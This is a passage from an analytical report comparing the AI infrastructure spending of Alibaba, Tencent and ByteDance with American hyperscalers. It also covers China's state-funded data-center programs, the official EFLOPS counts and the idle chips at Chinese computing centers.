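which is close to the actual 65.1 billion. The same calculation gives only 39 billion for April–June, whereas NextFin News reports payments of 59.3 billion, so supplier terms probably aren't the whole explanation. But they do show why cash payments tend to lag behind capex when a company is expanding quickly, and to exceed it when the company slows down.

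Alibaba's capex is already a cash figure, since the company lists it among the cash it used for investing. The fairer comparison for July–September is therefore between Alibaba's 50.5 billion yuan and Tencent's cash figure of 65.1 billion. On that measure Tencent spent 29% more than Alibaba, compared with 61% more on the headline figures.

Prepayments cause a bigger problem. Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter was an outflow of 69.1 billion yuan, made up as follows:

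2.6 (cash from operations) − 65.1 (capex payments) − 4.6 (media content) − 2.0 (leases) = −69.1 billion yuan.

The 2.6 billion is tiny for a company that made a profit of about 65 billion yuan in the quarter, mainly because Tencent had already subtracted large advance payments for computing capacity. 韦 reports that free cash flow would have been a positive 16.9 billion yuan without those payments, so they must have come to about 86 billion.

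Tencent thus paid more in advance for computing than it recorded as capex, and the capex figure excludes these prepayments. Capex payments and prepayments together came to 151 billion yuan, nearly twice the headline figure. Adding prepayments to capex quarter after quarter would be wrong, though, because a server that Tencent pays for in advance and later owns could appear in both totals. Mitchell expects prepayments to decline now that Tencent has signed long-term contracts, and to reverse in some quarters.

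Press reports don't always distinguish "cash capex" from prepayments. Yicai Global and 第一财经 treat them as the same thing in their accounts of Mitchell's remarks. NextFin News counts 51.4 billion yuan of prepayments as part of Tencent's capex payments in April–June, which is inconsistent with how Tencent presented its figures a quarter later.

It isn't clear what the 86 billion yuan bought. Tencent explained what the capacity is for but not who will own it. Companies normally class payments for machines they will own as investment, but Tencent put these payments under operations, which suggests that at least some of the money was for the use of other companies' machines.

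Alibaba seems to have paid in advance too. Its capex in April–June 2026 was 67.7 billion yuan and depreciation was about 11.8 billion, so the value of its property and equipment should have grown by about 56 billion. It grew by only 30 billion. Most of the missing 26 billion may be in the long-term part of "prepayments, receivables and other assets", which grew by 24 billion that quarter. Sales of equipment and currency movements could explain some of the gap. But if the missing money was mostly for equipment still on order, more than a third of the quarter's capex had not yet added any working computers by the end of June.

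### Rented computers and higher prices

Suppose a company needs servers that cost 10 billion yuan. If it buys them, it reports 10 billion yuan of capex. If it rents the same servers for four years at 3 billion a year, it normally reports no capex at all, and the rent becomes part of its running costs. The company can train the same models either way. (The figures are invented.)

Data centers are often partly owned and partly rented. For example, a company may fill a leased building with its own servers, and then only the servers count as capex. Tencent's lease payments from July to September were 2.0 billion yuan for all kinds of property, so it paid at most that much to lease data centers. Leaving out leased buildings therefore probably doesn't lower Tencent's spending figures much, at least when counting only payments already due.

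Computing capacity rented abroad could be a much larger one. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in another country usually records the rent as an operating cost, combined with other service or research costs. Lau told investors that the supply restrictions had reduced the advanced computing capacity available to Chinese companies overseas, whether rented or built, and that this might delay the release of Tencent's next model. This suggests that overseas capacity matters for Tencent's training, but the capex figures don't show how much it was renting.

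Alibaba's product development expenses hint at how much AI work capex leaves out. They rose by half in a year, from 15.0 billion yuan in April–June 2025 to 22.5 billion in April–June 2026. Alibaba attributed the rise mainly to technology infrastructure and research staff costs. Some of the infrastructure cost may be depreciation on servers already counted as capex, so adding product development expenses to capex could count some spending twice.

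Renting also makes changes in capex harder to interpret. If American rules force a company to give up rented chips abroad and buy domestic ones, its capex will rise even if its total computing capacity doesn't. A jump in capex after November 2026 could therefore reflect tighter limits rather than greater ambition.

Higher prices have a similar effect. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance's unnamed insiders all mention more expensive equipment or components. Nvidia plans to raise prices by more than 15% for deliveries from early 2027, according to NextFin News. To find how much more equipment a company is getting, one has to remove the price increase:

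growth in equipment = (1 + growth in spending) ÷ (1 + growth in prices) − 1

If average equipment prices rose by 30%, for example, Alibaba's 75% rise in spending would buy only 35% more equipment. ByteDance's increase from 160 billion to 200 billion yuan would buy about 4% less than the original budget would have bought at the old prices. The true price increase is uncertain and differs between memory, CPUs and AI chips, but ByteDance's extra 40 billion yuan is not evidence of a matching increase in its plans for AI.

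The same caution applies to Alibaba's pledge. The company pledged an amount of yuan, not a number of chips, so it can get ahead of schedule partly because prices have risen.

### How the companies pay

Alibaba's free cash flow fell from 73.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2025 to negative 46.6 billion the following year. AI infrastructure was only one of the reasons. Nearly three-quarters of the drop came from an 87 billion yuan fall in cash from operations, and Alibaba named both cloud infrastructure and its investment in "quick commerce", the fast delivery of meals and groceries, as causes.

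AI better explains the figures since then. In April–June 2026, Alibaba's operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan, slightly more than a year earlier, but capex was nearly three times that amount, leaving an outflow of 44.7 billion. The outflow in July–September was 34.5 billion. Smaller losses in quick commerce and larger advance payments from cloud customers kept it from being larger, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026). Cloud customers are thus funding some of Alibaba's building.

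Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, and owed about 267 billion in bank loans, notes and bonds. If cash kept flowing out at the April–June rate, these reserves would last more than two and a half years.

In August 2026, Alibaba raised HK$80 billion (about 69 billion yuan) by selling new shares, and said it would spend all the money on AI, chiefly infrastructure. That is roughly what it had spent on capex in April–June. The sale was its first since it listed in Hong Kong in 2019, and sovereign wealth funds took more than 40% of the shares, according to NextFin News. Selling shares gives part of a company's future profits to new owners, so a company with large reserves has little reason to do it unless it expects to spend heavily or is worried about depleting them.

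Tencent's finances changed faster. Its free cash flow was 58.5 billion yuan in July–September 2025, according to *Tencent beats expectations with 15% revenue growth, AI investments paying off*. It turned negative for the first time in April–June 2026, at minus 13.8 billion yuan, and fell to minus 69.1 billion in the next quarter. Tencent had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of June, but three months later it had 13.7 billion more debt than cash, even though it had raised a net 8.4 billion by selling investments.

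Its profits have been affected much less. Tencent (2026) reported a 10% rise in profit for the first half of the year, and profit in July–September was almost unchanged from a year earlier. This is partly because a company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. If Tencent buys a server for 100,000 yuan and expects it to last five years, its cash falls by 100,000 yuan when it pays, but its annual profit falls by only 20,000. Much of the cost of the 2026 purchases will therefore reduce profits in later years.

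In early September 2026, ByteDance was close to signing a three-year, $29.6 billion bank loan that can be extended to five years. It first sought $20 billion, but banks offered more than $30 billion. The interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark, compared with 0.85 points on its previous offshore loan. The stated use is "general corporate purposes", which Dina takes to mean data centers. ByteDance still made about $20 billion in profit in the first half of 2026, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. That was a few percent less than a year earlier, although revenue had grown by about 30%.

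Finance doesn't seem to have been the main limit for the three largest spenders in 2026. Alibaba had ample reserves, Tencent's net debt was less than three months' profit, and banks competed to lend to ByteDance. Baidu and the start-ups have much less financial slack. Logan Wright of Rhodium may still be right that finance will limit Chinese AI more than chips will in the long run.

### Commitment and its purpose

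Alibaba and Tencent have clearly committed to building a lot of AI infrastructure. The best evidence is the money they have already paid, followed by Tencent's long-term contracts, which are probably harder to get out of than Alibaba's public pledge. Reports about ByteDance's budget are weaker evidence, because the company can change an internal plan without anyone outside knowing. Its loan makes heavy spending more believable, but ByteDance could spend it on something else.

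The purpose of the commitment is much harder to determine. Tencent gave four uses for its prepayments: upgrading its Hy models, running WorkBuddy, adding AI to its other products and serving cloud customers. Only the first is mainly about building better models, and Tencent doesn't break down the published total by use. Lau also pointed out that the finished infrastructure can both train new models and answer users' requests. Tencent could therefore shift capacity between training and serving users later without buying anything.

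Alibaba explains its capex by customer demand. Wu has said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years, and he wants Alibaba's cloud business to earn more than $100 billion a year from outside customers by 2030, with a profit margin of 20%. If he is right about the returns, a company with no interest in AGI would make the same investment. But these explanations are for shareholders, who want to hear about returns, so they naturally stress customers over AGI. Wu spoke much more about AGI to developers.

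The forecasts for 2028 are slightly more informative. Tencent expects its spending to start falling after 2027, and Alibaba expects its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, said the company would invest prudently according to market conditions and try to reach positive free cash flow as early as possible, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. A company that believed AGI was close, and that the first to build it would take nearly everything, would probably be less eager to bring its spending back in line with its income. The forecasts are only modest evidence against the view that these two companies are racing to build AGI, because managers who privately wanted to race would still need to reassure investors.

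## Comparison with American spending

Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026, less than a fifth of what the six largest American hyperscalers plan to spend. Meta alone forecasts spending of $135–145 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

| Capital expenditure, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
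|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese companies | 65 | 140 | 165 |
| American hyperscalers | 400–430 (four companies) | 785 (six) | 1,000 (six) |
| American total ÷ Chinese total | 6.2–6.6 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Gap | 335–365 | 645 | 835 |

The figures are Moody's, as reported by Crowdfund Insider, except for the 2025 American total, which is a rough estimate from company figures. Amazon spent $128 billion that year (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Late in the year, Google's parent, Alphabet, expected to spend $91–93 billion (Reuters, 2025, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*), and Meta expected to spend $70–72 billion, according to Newsday. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives growth rates that imply Microsoft spent about $35 billion in July–September 2025, and the estimate assumes it spent $25–35 billion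 in each of the other quarters. Adding Oracle and CoreWeave, the other two companies in Moody's six, would raise the 2025 ratio.

Chinese spending is growing faster in 2026. It is up 115% in dollars, or closer to 100% in yuan because the yuan has strengthened, while the four American companies are up by something like 65–85%. Yet the gap in dollars is widening by almost $300 billion. If U and C are American and Chinese spending, and g is the growth rate of each, the gap shrinks only when

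g(C) > (U ÷ C) × g(U).

With American spending at 5.6 times Chinese spending and growing 27% in 2027, Chinese spending would have to grow by about 150% to keep the dollar gap from widening, but Moody's expects it to grow by 18%.

The ratio of Chinese to American spending has also been steadier than the forecasts for either country. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (November 2025) predicted that the top Chinese internet companies would invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15–20% of the American level. Moody's figure is twice that, but it is still only 18% of the American figure, because American plans grew about as fast. A steady ratio is roughly what one would expect if Chinese companies were following the leaders at a distance, but a worldwide rise in AI demand and memory chip prices would have much the same effect.

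### Which companies are in the totals

A Moody's update from 30 November put the combined spending of six American cloud providers at $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). The six are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, the software company Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

It is less clear which Chinese companies are included, because press accounts of the Moody's report give figures for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance but no complete list. A rough sum suggests that these four could make up the whole $140 billion. If the exchange rate is 6.8 yuan to the dollar and spending in the last quarter of 2026 is similar to recent quarters, Alibaba would spend about $30 billion over the year, Tencent $35 billion and Baidu $7 billion. That leaves about $68 billion, and Moody's cites a Bloomberg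 report that ByteDance plans to spend up to $70 billion in 2026.

Nearly half of the Chinese total may depend on ByteDance, a private company, spending at the top of its range. If it instead spends the 200 billion yuan ($29 billion) in its May plan, the four Chinese companies would spend about $100 billion in total, and the American total would be nearly eight times as large.

The American figures are firmer because the companies publish forecasts and update them every quarter. After the third-quarter results, Amazon still expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Alphabet $195–205 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Together the four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. They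 spent more than $210 billion in July–September, about 1.5 times what Moody's expects the Chinese companies to spend in the whole year.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably reach $1 trillion, not counting Oracle or CoreWeave. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) gives a higher forecast, but its six companies include SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, instead of CoreWeave. American companies are forecast to spend six to eight times as much as Chinese companies in 2027, depending on the forecaster and which companies are counted.

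### Share of revenue

Chinese companies are much smaller than American ones, so analysts also compare capital intensity, usually capex divided by revenue. It shows how much of its business a company is putting into long-lived assets. The figures for July–September 2026 are:

| Company | Capex | Revenue | Capex ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan | 207.3 billion yuan | 39% |
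| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan | 271.5 billion yuan | 19% |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $201.9 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $127 billion | 40% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $64.6 billion | 54% |

The American capex figures come from Fitzgerald. Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026) reported their own revenue, and Alphabet's is calculated from the 40.3% share in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). For 2026 as a whole, S&P estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend about $750 billion, or 38% of their revenue, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. As a share of revenue, Tencent spent as much as the American companies and Alibaba spent half as much.

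The table also makes it possible to separate the effect of size from the effect of intensity. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent 8.5 times as much as Alibaba and Tencent:

8.5 (capex) = 5.6 (revenue) × 1.5 (capex per dollar of revenue)

Most of the spending gap between these five companies thus comes from the American companies' larger revenues. If Alibaba and Tencent had invested the same share of revenue as the three American companies, the Americans would still have outspent them by 5.6 to 1. This calculation leaves out Microsoft and ByteDance. If ByteDance invested a very large share of its revenue, including it would bring the Chinese share closer to the American one.

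Capex as a share of revenue can mislead when one of the companies is a retailer. Suppose two companies have identical cloud businesses, each with revenue of $50 billion and capex of $20 billion, and one of them also owns supermarkets that sell $150 billion of groceries. The company with supermarkets spends 10% of its revenue on capex and the other spends 40%, although they are making the same effort in AI. Most of the grocery revenue goes to suppliers, so it isn't available for data centers.

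Amazon's accounts show how large the effect can be. Its cloud division, AWS, made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, whereas its North American stores and related services made $8.7 billion on $112.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). AWS's capex was $51.1 billion, more than its sales. Amazon also had capex outside AWS, and its $220 billion plan includes robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio.

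Alibaba's 19% therefore understates its effort compared with Tencent, which has no comparable retail business. But Amazon is also a retailer, and its share was twice Alibaba's, so retail probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

Tencent's 39% share comes from one quarter, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Its capex a year earlier was 13.0 billion yuan, about 6% of its quarterly revenue in 2026. Using cash payments instead of recorded capex lowers the latest share from 39% to 31%. If quarterly revenue averaged about 200 billion yuan, Tencent's share over the first nine months of 2026 was about 28%. Tencent expects quarterly cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027, so a share of around 30% may last. The 39% looks more like a high point, and comparing it with S&P's full-year 38% somewhat overstates Tencent's relative spending.

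### Share of cash flow and GDP

Comparing capex with operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it buys equipment, avoids much of the retail problem. By this measure, the Chinese companies can appear to be trying harder than the Americans. Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow in July–September, and Meta's was about 106%. Amazon's was about 125% over the 12 months to September. Alibaba's was about 300% in April–September (118 billion yuan of capex against about 39 billion of operating cash flow).

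That ratio is so high partly because Alibaba's cash flow has collapsed. The company generated about 163 billion yuan from operations in the year to March 2025, before the worst of its losses on fast delivery. At that rate, its July–September capex would have been about 124% of operating cash flow, almost the same as Amazon's figure. A price war in meal delivery can therefore raise the ratio, and make a company look more committed to AI, without any increase in AI spending.

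Tencent's ratio is even harder to interpret. Without adjustment, its capex payments were 25 times its operating cash flow. Adding the 86 billion yuan of advance payments back to operating cash flow lowers the ratio to 73%, and also counting them as investment raises it to 170%. The last figure probably comes closest to measuring the strain on Tencent's cash that quarter, but it isn't comparable with Alphabet's 121% without the same adjustment to Alphabet's accounts.

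Measured against national income, China is well behind. American output in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion and Chinese output roughly $21 trillion at market exchange rates, so Moody's totals come to about 2.5% of GDP for the United States and 0.7% for China. The United States is ahead by a factor of 3.7. (These are only a way of scaling the totals. Companies spend some of the money abroad and import much of the equipment, so the percentages don't measure AI's contribution to GDP.)

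### What company totals omit

Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* (2026) warns that company figures may understate Chinese spending, because state-backed telecom companies and a wide range of other firms are also building. Even to lower the 2026 ratio of American to Chinese spending from 5.6 to 3, China would need about $120 billion of uncounted spending, almost as much as Moody's counts, assuming the American total is complete.

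Aberdeen puts spending since 2022 at more than $865 billion for American technology companies and about $67 billion for Chinese ones, a gap of about 13 times. Moody's finds almost that much Chinese spending in 2025 alone, so the two must be counting different companies or different kinds of spending, and the size of the gap depends heavily on that choice.

The American total isn't complete either. It includes CoreWeave but not the smaller specialist cloud companies, and it excludes most of what the big companies have promised to buy or rent. Moody's counted about $2.8 trillion of such commitments by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). By the end of October these commitments had passed $3 trillion, including more than $1 trillion by Alphabet, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元*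 (2026). *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026) reports that S&P thinks the companies probably have more AI-linked liabilities than outsiders know about.

Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas show how data center spending can fall outside a company's capex. The projects are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will contribute 20% and its partners the rest, about $33 billion, and Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even Meta's 20% will appear in its capex.

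The $3 trillion in commitments suggests that annual capex understates the American lead. But it should not be added to annual spending, because it covers many years and some of it will become capex later. It also includes energy contracts. And if CoreWeave buys servers and rents them to Microsoft, adding CoreWeave's purchase to Microsoft's rental contract counts the same machines twice. Tencent's advance payments, about $13 billion in one quarter, are a much smaller Chinese counterpart.

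Company totals assign spending to the home country of the company that owns the equipment, wherever the equipment is. A Google data center in Finland counts as American spending, and an Alibaba data center in Malaysia would count as Chinese. Goldman reports that Chinese companies plan to build in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, although they earn 90–95% of their revenue at home. If a Chinese developer rents chips abroad from an American cloud company, the chips count toward the American total even though they serve Chinese AI. Moody's says data center buildings and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China, so the gap in facilities is smaller than the gap in dollars.

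### Whether a sixfold gap shows that China isn't racing

ChinaTalk's skeptic used an early version of this argument in 2025. It assumes that a company in a race would spend about as much as its rivals. Alibaba and Tencent couldn't easily have done that, because even at American levels of spending intensity they would have spent far less. A gap of this size is therefore likely whether or not they want AGI, so it is only weak evidence about their aims.

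The spending gap matters more for whether a Chinese attempt at AGI could succeed than for whether China is making one. If AGI takes a fixed amount of computing, the larger absolute budget has the advantage, however great a sacrifice the smaller one requires. But Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024, when it was already one of the world's leading AI developers, and ByteDance is considering more than that. ByteDance's budget is large enough to enter a race to AGI, though it may well be too small to win, because the frontier has moved since 2024, equipment costs more and ByteDance can't buy the best chips freely.

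Those who think China is racing reply that spending should be measured against a company's resources. This is a better way to judge a company's intentions than comparing dollars, and it makes Tencent, at least, look about as committed to building as Amazon. But it doesn't show what either company is building for. Fitzgerald counts how often the American companies mention superintelligence in their quarterly remarks, and the latest count was zero for both Amazon and Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the spending by predicting that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta, by contrast, referred to "personal superintelligence for everyone" in its results announcement. If Amazon can spend 39% of its revenue to serve cloud customers, Tencent could be spending heavily for the same reason.

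A company's means also include what it can raise from investors. Caixin Global reports Moody's view that American companies can raise money much more easily, with higher share prices and deeper bond markets. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in a single quarter, nearly as much as ByteDance's entire three-year loan. It also sold $12.4 billion of new shares. S&P expects all six companies on its list to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Alibaba hopes its free cash flow will be positive again in the second half of 2028. Chinese companies or their investors may be less willing to let cash run down.

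The same reply weakens the racing view when applied to the Chinese state. A government can tax, borrow and direct banks to lend, so national output is a better measure of its means than Tencent's revenue. If China put the same share of GDP into this equipment as American companies do, it would spend about $515 billion a year. Counted Chinese spending is little more than a quarter of that. It is hard to see why a government that regarded AGI as a national emergency would settle for so little, unless there were no chips to buy with most of the extra money.

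## State-funded data centers and shared computing networks

Public money in China pays mainly for computing that many organisations can share, and local governments and the state telecom operators build much of it.

### What public money has built

The central government began its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program in early 2022. Most of China's technology companies are near the east coast, where land and electricity are expensive. Western regions have cheaper land, cooler weather and plenty of wind and solar power. The government chose eight regions as national hubs and planned ten clusters of data centers inside them. Four hubs serve large markets around Beijing, Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou.

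By August 2024 the program had received about $6.1 billion of public investment, or about $28 billion including private money, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data center company Introl. Not all of this money was for AI. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that many western sites still did mostly general computing and storage.

Local governments have also built "intelligent computing centers", data centers full of AI chips that they rent out. China had nearly 20 in 2021, according to the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. By late 2025 more than 30 cities were developing them, and the central government was encouraging construction somewhat ahead of demand. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offered electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large sites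 that used domestic chips.

Most of these centers were probably small. The Chinese magazine Caijing, cited by ChinaTalk, found at least 30 tenders for them between January and mid-October 2024, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan. That averages about 0.9 billion yuan per project, enough to buy perhaps a few thousand chips.

The telecom operators spent more. China Mobile planned to invest 47.5 billion yuan in computing in 2024 and China Telecom 37 billion, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together were on course to make about 130 billion in capital expenditures. China Mobile sought bids for more than 9,200 servers containing roughly 37,000–74,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) describes the company as now deploying gigawatt-scale parks, each of which could power several hundred thousand AI chips.

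Governments subsidise users of computing as well as builders. Some cities give small firms compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting computing. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the DigiChina forum that the new five-year plan also supports government purchases of computing services and compute leasing, and is meant to lower costs for small and medium-sized firms. Vouchers spread money over many small buyers, so they are a poor way to pay for a frontier training run.

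A national investment fund could concentrate money on a few developers much more easily. China set one up for AI in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, but that is less than Tencent's capital spending in July–September 2026.

### The plans to 2030

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. According to the unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, most of the money would come from government bonds and state funds. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of the sites, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The sum excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

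Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years when they launched guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025. Bloomberg's report therefore adds more about who would pay for and run the network than about its size.

NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi gave a larger figure in public on 31 July, saying that computing networks should attract 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes the estimate to "relevant institutions". The figure is a forecast of investment by many parties, not a state budget.

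Several other large totals are in circulation, and it is easy to mix them up:

| Total for about five years | Per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | $59 billion | National data center network, mostly with state money (draft plan) |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | $112 billion | Information infrastructure, under the industry ministry's plan |
| 4 trillion yuan | $118 billion | Computing networks, mostly with companies' money |
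| At least 5 trillion yuan | $147 billion | The draft data center plan plus work on the power grid |
| 25 trillion yuan | $740 billion | Six kinds of network, including water, power and logistics |

The 3.8 trillion figure comes from TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), and the 25 trillion figure comes from Caixin's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). The totals overlap, so adding them would count some money several times. The 5 trillion yuan is nearly $150 billion a year, but about three-fifths of that would go to the power grid, so it does not measure state spending on AI data centers.

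The NDRC's forecast of 4 trillion yuan works out to $118 billion a year, less than the $140 billion that Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend in 2026. The NDRC may be leaving out some things that count as capex, such as overseas data centers and warehouses. Even so, its forecast doesn't imply a large amount of state money on top of what the companies spend.

Most of the 2 trillion yuan that Bloomberg reported might be additional to Moody's total. If none of it overlapped with that total and the state spent it evenly across the years, Chinese spending in 2026 would be about $199 billion, and the United States would spend about 3.9 times as much as China instead of 5.6 times.

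The program also includes underground pipes, for which Jiang expected 5 trillion yuan of investment, and water networks, for which CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, gives more than 6 trillion. Xinhua says the wider program is meant to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. The amounts don't show how Beijing ranks its priorities, because planners can expect companies to fund AI but not sewers. Still, this looks more like an infrastructure program that includes computing than a crash program to build AGI.

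### What the exaflop totals measure

Chinese officials report the country's AI computing capacity in EFLOPS, or exaflops. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. The official counts have risen very quickly:

| End of | Official count (EFLOPS) | H100-equivalents, if all in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
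| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.8 million |

周 and 赵 report in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026) that the September count was 146% higher than a year earlier. Tao cites a projection by the market research firm IDC of 2,782 EFLOPS for 2028, a level the official count has nearly reached two years early. Capacity now needs to grow by only about 37% a year to meet the 2030 target.

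The right-hand column uses the H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and is more precise, but an H100 does roughly 15 times as many operations per second in FP16 as in ordinary FP32. A country could therefore report several times more capacity without adding hardware, by changing the format it reports.

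China's official AI computing figures probably switched to a different numerical precision in the first half of 2025. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites an industry ministry figure of 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Six months later the figure was 788 EFLOPS, which Tao labels as FP16. China can't have installed nearly eight times its existing stock in half a year. CAICT's white paper converted AI computing to FP32, and the older official figure was probably in FP32 too. The series looks consistent from mid-2025, because the ministry's reported growth of 177% to June 2026 starts from 788 EFLOPS.

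The way analysts count machines also affects the total. For its world estimate, CAICT multiplied the number of AI servers shipped in each of the previous six years by the average speed of that year's servers, and added the results. This method counts every server shipped, including those switched off or not yet installed. For all kinds of computing in China in 2021, the white paper gives 140 EFLOPS measured by infrastructure and 202 EFLOPS measured by devices.

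Even a consistent count combines chips suited to different tasks. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia's H20 had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its high memory bandwidth made it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. The official total counts about 1,000 H100s or 6,700 H20s as one EFLOPS, although the H100s would be much easier to use for a big training run and the H20s could answer far more requests.

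There is no official American figure to compare with China's March count of 1,882 EFLOPS, because private companies own most of the equipment and use different standards. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the March count with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. But the Top500 uses a more demanding number format, and China has stopped submitting its best machines. The article estimates that converting the March count to the Top500 standard would reduce it to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS. The "6,000 times" figure comes mostly from the different formats and missing entries, so it is weak evidence of hidden Chinese computing.

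The official numbers have some value. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports an estimate of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, based on both supply and demand, which is in the same range as the September count. The series is useful for tracking growth within China, as long as the ministry doesn't change its method again, but much less useful for judging whether any developer could train a frontier model.

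### Why so many chips were idle

Customers used about 560 million of the 1.7 billion chip-hours available at Chinese AI computing centers in the first half of 2024, according to an estimate by the Chinese outlet TMTPost, cited by ChinaTalk. That capacity is equivalent to about 390,000 chips available around the clock, with about 260,000 idle on average. Chinese developers were complaining of a chip shortage during the same period.

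Both things could be true because many of the idle chips were of little use to the developers. During the AI boom of 2023, companies and local governments with no experience of AI bought chips because they expected to profit from owning them. They put the chips in scattered data centers, often with slow networks and little technical support. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud distinguished real clusters of 10,000 GPUs from "fake" and "pseudo" ones. In a "fake" cluster, the GPUs were spread across several places. In a "pseudo" cluster, they were in one data center but couldn't work together on a single model.

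Domestic chips added to the problem because most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, and customers had to adapt it before they could use Huawei's. Caijing found the worst idleness at centers run by telecom operators and local governments, which relied more on domestic chips.

Demand for computing power to train models also fell, as many of the dozens of companies that had started training their own large models in 2023 gave up within a year. TMTPost estimated that developers of only about 10% of China's 188 approved models were still training them by October 2024, although ChinaTalk warns that the figure has no clear source. Use of finished models was growing fast, but not yet fast enough to replace the lost demand from training. Introl reports that the monthly rent for a server with H100s fell from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan.

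The government responded by restricting construction. The NDRC stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, with possible exceptions for sites that were in the eight hubs and used Huawei chips. Some local governments became stricter too. Dezhou, a city in Shandong, required the contractor for a 200 million yuan center to operate it for at least five years and earn a minimum annual revenue from it.

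The nationwide utilisation rate of computing facilities was 71.4% as of June 2026, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026). This rate is not directly comparable with the one-third figure for 2024, because it covers computing facilities in general and may count occupied racks rather than chips in use. A closer comparison may be TMTPost's estimate that average rack use was under 60% in 2024, and by that measure utilisation has improved modestly.

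Usage figures are stronger evidence of rising demand. China's models now process more than 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) a day, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, according to CGTN. The 2024 surplus seems to have come partly from a pause between the first rush to train models and their mass use, as some Chinese cloud companies predicted at the time.

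### How compute pooling works

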